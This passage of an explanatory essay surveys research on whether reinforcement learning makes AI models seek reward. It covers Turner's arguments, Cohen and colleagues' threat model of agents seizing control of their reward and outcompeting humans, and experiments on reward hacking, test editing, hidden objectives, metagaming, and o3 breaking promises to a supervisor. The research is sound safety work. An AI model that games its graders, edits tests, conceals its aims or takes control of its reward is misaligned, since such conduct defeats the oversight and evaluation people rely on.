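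In Turner's example, an AI puts rubbish in a bin and a person presses a button to reward it. The AI's computations at that moment concern rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. If the AI later finds out how the button works, it can predict that pressing the button would make it press the button more often, but its training has given it no reason to want that. If it has come to care about tidying, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because an AI devoted to pressing buttons would do less tidying.

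Turner argues that selecting for policies with high reward need not produce policies that aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that coincides with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, yet most people don't make that their main aim.

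Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms find the policy with the highest reward. Turner answers that their conditions do not hold in realistic settings. One condition is that the agent tries every action at least once, and an agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

The argument does not rule out what Turner calls a reward optimiser, an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. An agent could become one if it was already thinking about reward when it acted, because training would then strengthen those thoughts too. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, later stressed that its main point, that reward-seeking behaviour does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, is compatible with such behaviour occurring.

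### When a model already knows about reward

How far the argument applies to language models depends on what they know before reinforcement learning starts. Suppose a policy acts on one of two motives in each attempt, either to do the task or to please the grader (whatever scores its answers). Suppose also that each training step multiplies the probability of a motive by exp(η × its average reward), as an ideal step does for answers. If the average reward is 0.8 for doing the task and 0.9 for pleasing the grader, and η = 0.5, the odds of the grader motive grow by about 5% per step.

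| Starting probability of the grader motive | Average reward for pleasing the grader | Probability after 92 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 1% |
| 1% | 0.9 | 50% |

The 2022 essay mostly addressed the first row, where the agent has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Turner revised this view in a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025). Language models learn the concept of reward from their pretraining text, so they can reason about it from the start of reinforcement learning. That text may also teach them that clever AIs pursue reward, and they may come to act that way. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously.

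The two lower rows differ only in whether a model gets more reward by pleasing the grader than by doing the task. With a perfect grader, wanting to please the grader and wanting to do the task would produce equally good answers, so training would neither favor the first motive nor remove it. With a flawed grader, a model that wants to please it and can predict its scores gets more reward wherever those scores depart from what the designers intended.

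Predicting the grader also works across many kinds of task, so Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to encourage it. In 2022, Turner acknowledged that if the same policy trains on mazes and sonnets, every task could strengthen reasoning about reward, while specialised skills would be strengthened only by the tasks that use them. He added that an interest in the tasks themselves would explain the same high scores.

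### An agent that has to infer its goal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a more worrying conclusion by considering a different agent. This agent is highly capable, plans ahead in an unfamiliar environment, and must learn its goal from its rewards. If people send it a large reward because they like something about the world, the agent can explain the reward by inferring either that they wanted that state of the world or that they wanted the reward itself to be sent.

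Both explanations predict the same past rewards, so by Bayes' rule those rewards leave their relative odds where they began:

P(sending | data) / P(state | data) = P(sending) / P(state)

Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the goal was the sending of the reward itself. This gives the agent an incentive to take control of how the reward reaches it.

The strength of this incentive depends on what the agent would give up by taking control. Suppose the task brings a reward 90% of the time. If the agent could guarantee the reward and still do the task, it would lose nothing if the goal was the task itself, and gain 10 percentage points if the goal was for the reward to be sent. Any probability above zero of the second goal would then be reason enough to take control. If the agent had to abandon the task, it would need to be more than 90% confident in the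 second goal.

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the paper's gravest conclusion, that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy. The conclusion depends on assumptions, and Cohen asks whether researchers could design agents for which they don't hold. The paper discusses, with reservations, myopia as a possible safeguard, meaning that the agent plans only for the near future. Ordinary RLHF is myopic in a sense, because each answer is a single-step decision. An agent that works for hours on a computer has more opportunities to interfere with its scoring.

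Cohen and colleagues and Turner could both be right. Cohen and colleagues describe what an agent would do if its goal were whatever its rewards indicate, and Turner doubts that policy-gradient training reliably produces such an agent. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, likewise treats the incentive to tamper as arising only under some conditions. The dispute about language models is therefore largely empirical.

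### Cheating without wanting reward

Models often cheat on tests, but Turner argues that this does not show that they aim at reward. Turner distinguishes two kinds of behaviour that are both called "reward hacking". In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well, for example by writing the expected test results into its program. In reward optimisation, a model tries to increase the reward for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function. Turner argues that almost all observed cases are specification gaming.

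Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong desire to tamper, but a model could want reward and pursue it without tampering. He concedes that nobody has a reliable test for such motives. Even when a model writes that it wants a higher reward, it may only mean that it wants to do well.

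Several readers of the 2025 essay thought the distinction was less clear than that. One argued that OpenAI's o3 wants to "solve the task", in a sense that can include tampering with the tests, and that this goal is closer to reward than to what users intend. Another asked why the distinction matters if a deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite. A third replied that protecting the scoring system would matter more if a model wanted the reward itself, and that future models may keep learning after release.

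### A model built to please reward models

Researchers can make a model aim at what it believes a reward model prefers. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes such a model, trained by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), which used the same model as a test case, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught it 52 false claims about reward models. Two of these were that reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate, and that they penalise a feature of the Kotlin programming language.

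The model exploited these supposed biases, including some it had not practised exploiting. A general tendency to please reward models would explain the unpractised cases, but memorised habits would not. Because the biases were not real, the case also shows that a model can aim at what it believes earns reward rather than at anything a real reward model measures. Further training taught the model to hide its objective, and teams of researchers then tried to uncover it.

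Marks and colleagues set out to build such a model, so their result shows that this kind of goal is possible, but not how often ordinary training produces one. A November 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, comes closer to ordinary training. It examines what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating. According to a summary by Højmark and colleagues, such training made models misbehave more often on prompts unlike those they had trained on. Their explanation is that the models came to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task.

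Cheating during training could also lead to wider misbehaviour by teaching the model a broader lesson about what behaviour is acceptable, without giving it any interest in the grader. In support of this reading, developers can partly prevent the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that the cheating is allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still earns reward for cheating but learns something different from it, which fits Turner's claim that the effect of a reward depends on the computations it strengthens. Models can still generalise badly after inoculation prompting.

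### Reasoning about graders

Some evidence comes from OpenAI's o3, which nobody built to seek reward. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task's story, such as whether hidden tests will run later. Metagaming became more common during training, both in honesty tests and in difficult engineering tasks. In at least one test, the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase there.

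Successful reward hacking stayed very rare over the same period. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran some of the evaluations from Anthropic's study and found no misaligned behaviour. A model can therefore reason more and more about its grader without developing the kind of cheating behaviour that Anthropic's training produced. A sceptical reply, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

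Safety training reduced metagaming unevenly. On a test that tempts the model to falsify records, the share of samples with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, but on an impossible coding task it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether, where metagaming fell, the model stopped reasoning about graders or only stopped writing such thoughts down. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, further capabilities training increased reasoning about reward even in models that had already gone through safety training.

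### Changing what the model believes

A model's written reasoning may not show why it acted, so Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested behaviour instead. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and changes its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards. They measured this by changing that belief and observing what the model did.

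The researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers that treated the grader's preference as a fact. They did not just state the preference in the prompt, because the model might have disbelieved it or recognised a test. The documents never showed a model acting on the preference, so the model had no example to copy.

In early trials, a model that learned of the grader's preference sometimes assumed that users or developers shared it. The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred a behaviour and OpenAI's leadership preferred its opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the two copies show the behaviour, the measure of reward-seeking is

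log[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − log[R₂/(1 − R₂)]

A positive value means that the model favours the grader. To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly showed whom each version had been trained to please. On three other tests, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to that version's weak training and the original model's bias.

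They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 from before its safety training, using harmless choices of programming style such as single or double quotation marks. The model sided with the grader more often as training progressed. Its choices changed little when other authorities, such as users and the leadership, were in conflict, so it was not just becoming more responsive to the documents in general.

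In a further test with higher stakes, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the log-odds scale, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. The late checkpoint had broken the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. A second test, about falsifying records, showed a similar pattern.

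The condition that produced the 9% figure comes close to the choice in Turner's definition. The leadership wanted the task finished, the grader wanted honesty, and the model usually gave up the task. But it may have kept its promise partly because the documents made honesty more prominent, as the researchers suspect. To meet the stricter test in Turner's later prediction, a model would have to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied settings and try to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 checkpoints followed the grader's supposed preferences, but the experiment does not show them trying to control the grader.

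Training that rewards cheating also increased the measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to edit the tests for their own code. In conflicts over one feature of programming style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. The documents never mentioned the cheats that these models had learned. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b developed stronger reward-seeking than Kimi, which is consistent with its larger rise.

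The evidence of an increase during ordinary training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. The measure does not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

### Signs in other models

Højmark and colleagues review related observations from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adapted its answers. A monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

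An experiment on Claude Fable 5 goes further by testing for causation. Anthropic's researchers found an internal representation of graders and pushed the network's activity away from it. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so some of that reward depended on representing the grader. This supports the argument that predicting the grader increases reward. It does not show that reward was the model's goal, since a student can study past exam papers without caring about marks for their own sake.

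Højmark and colleagues also cite a June 2026 evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

All these models were trained with reinforcement learning on scores for their own answers. A policy trained with DPO never receives such scores, but the comparisons it trains on still contain information about what judges like, and it could in principle learn to predict the judges. A model trained without a reward model could therefore still come to aim at its evaluators' approval. Offline DPO does remove one source of pressure toward that aim, because it never rewards a policy for a trick the policy discovers during training.
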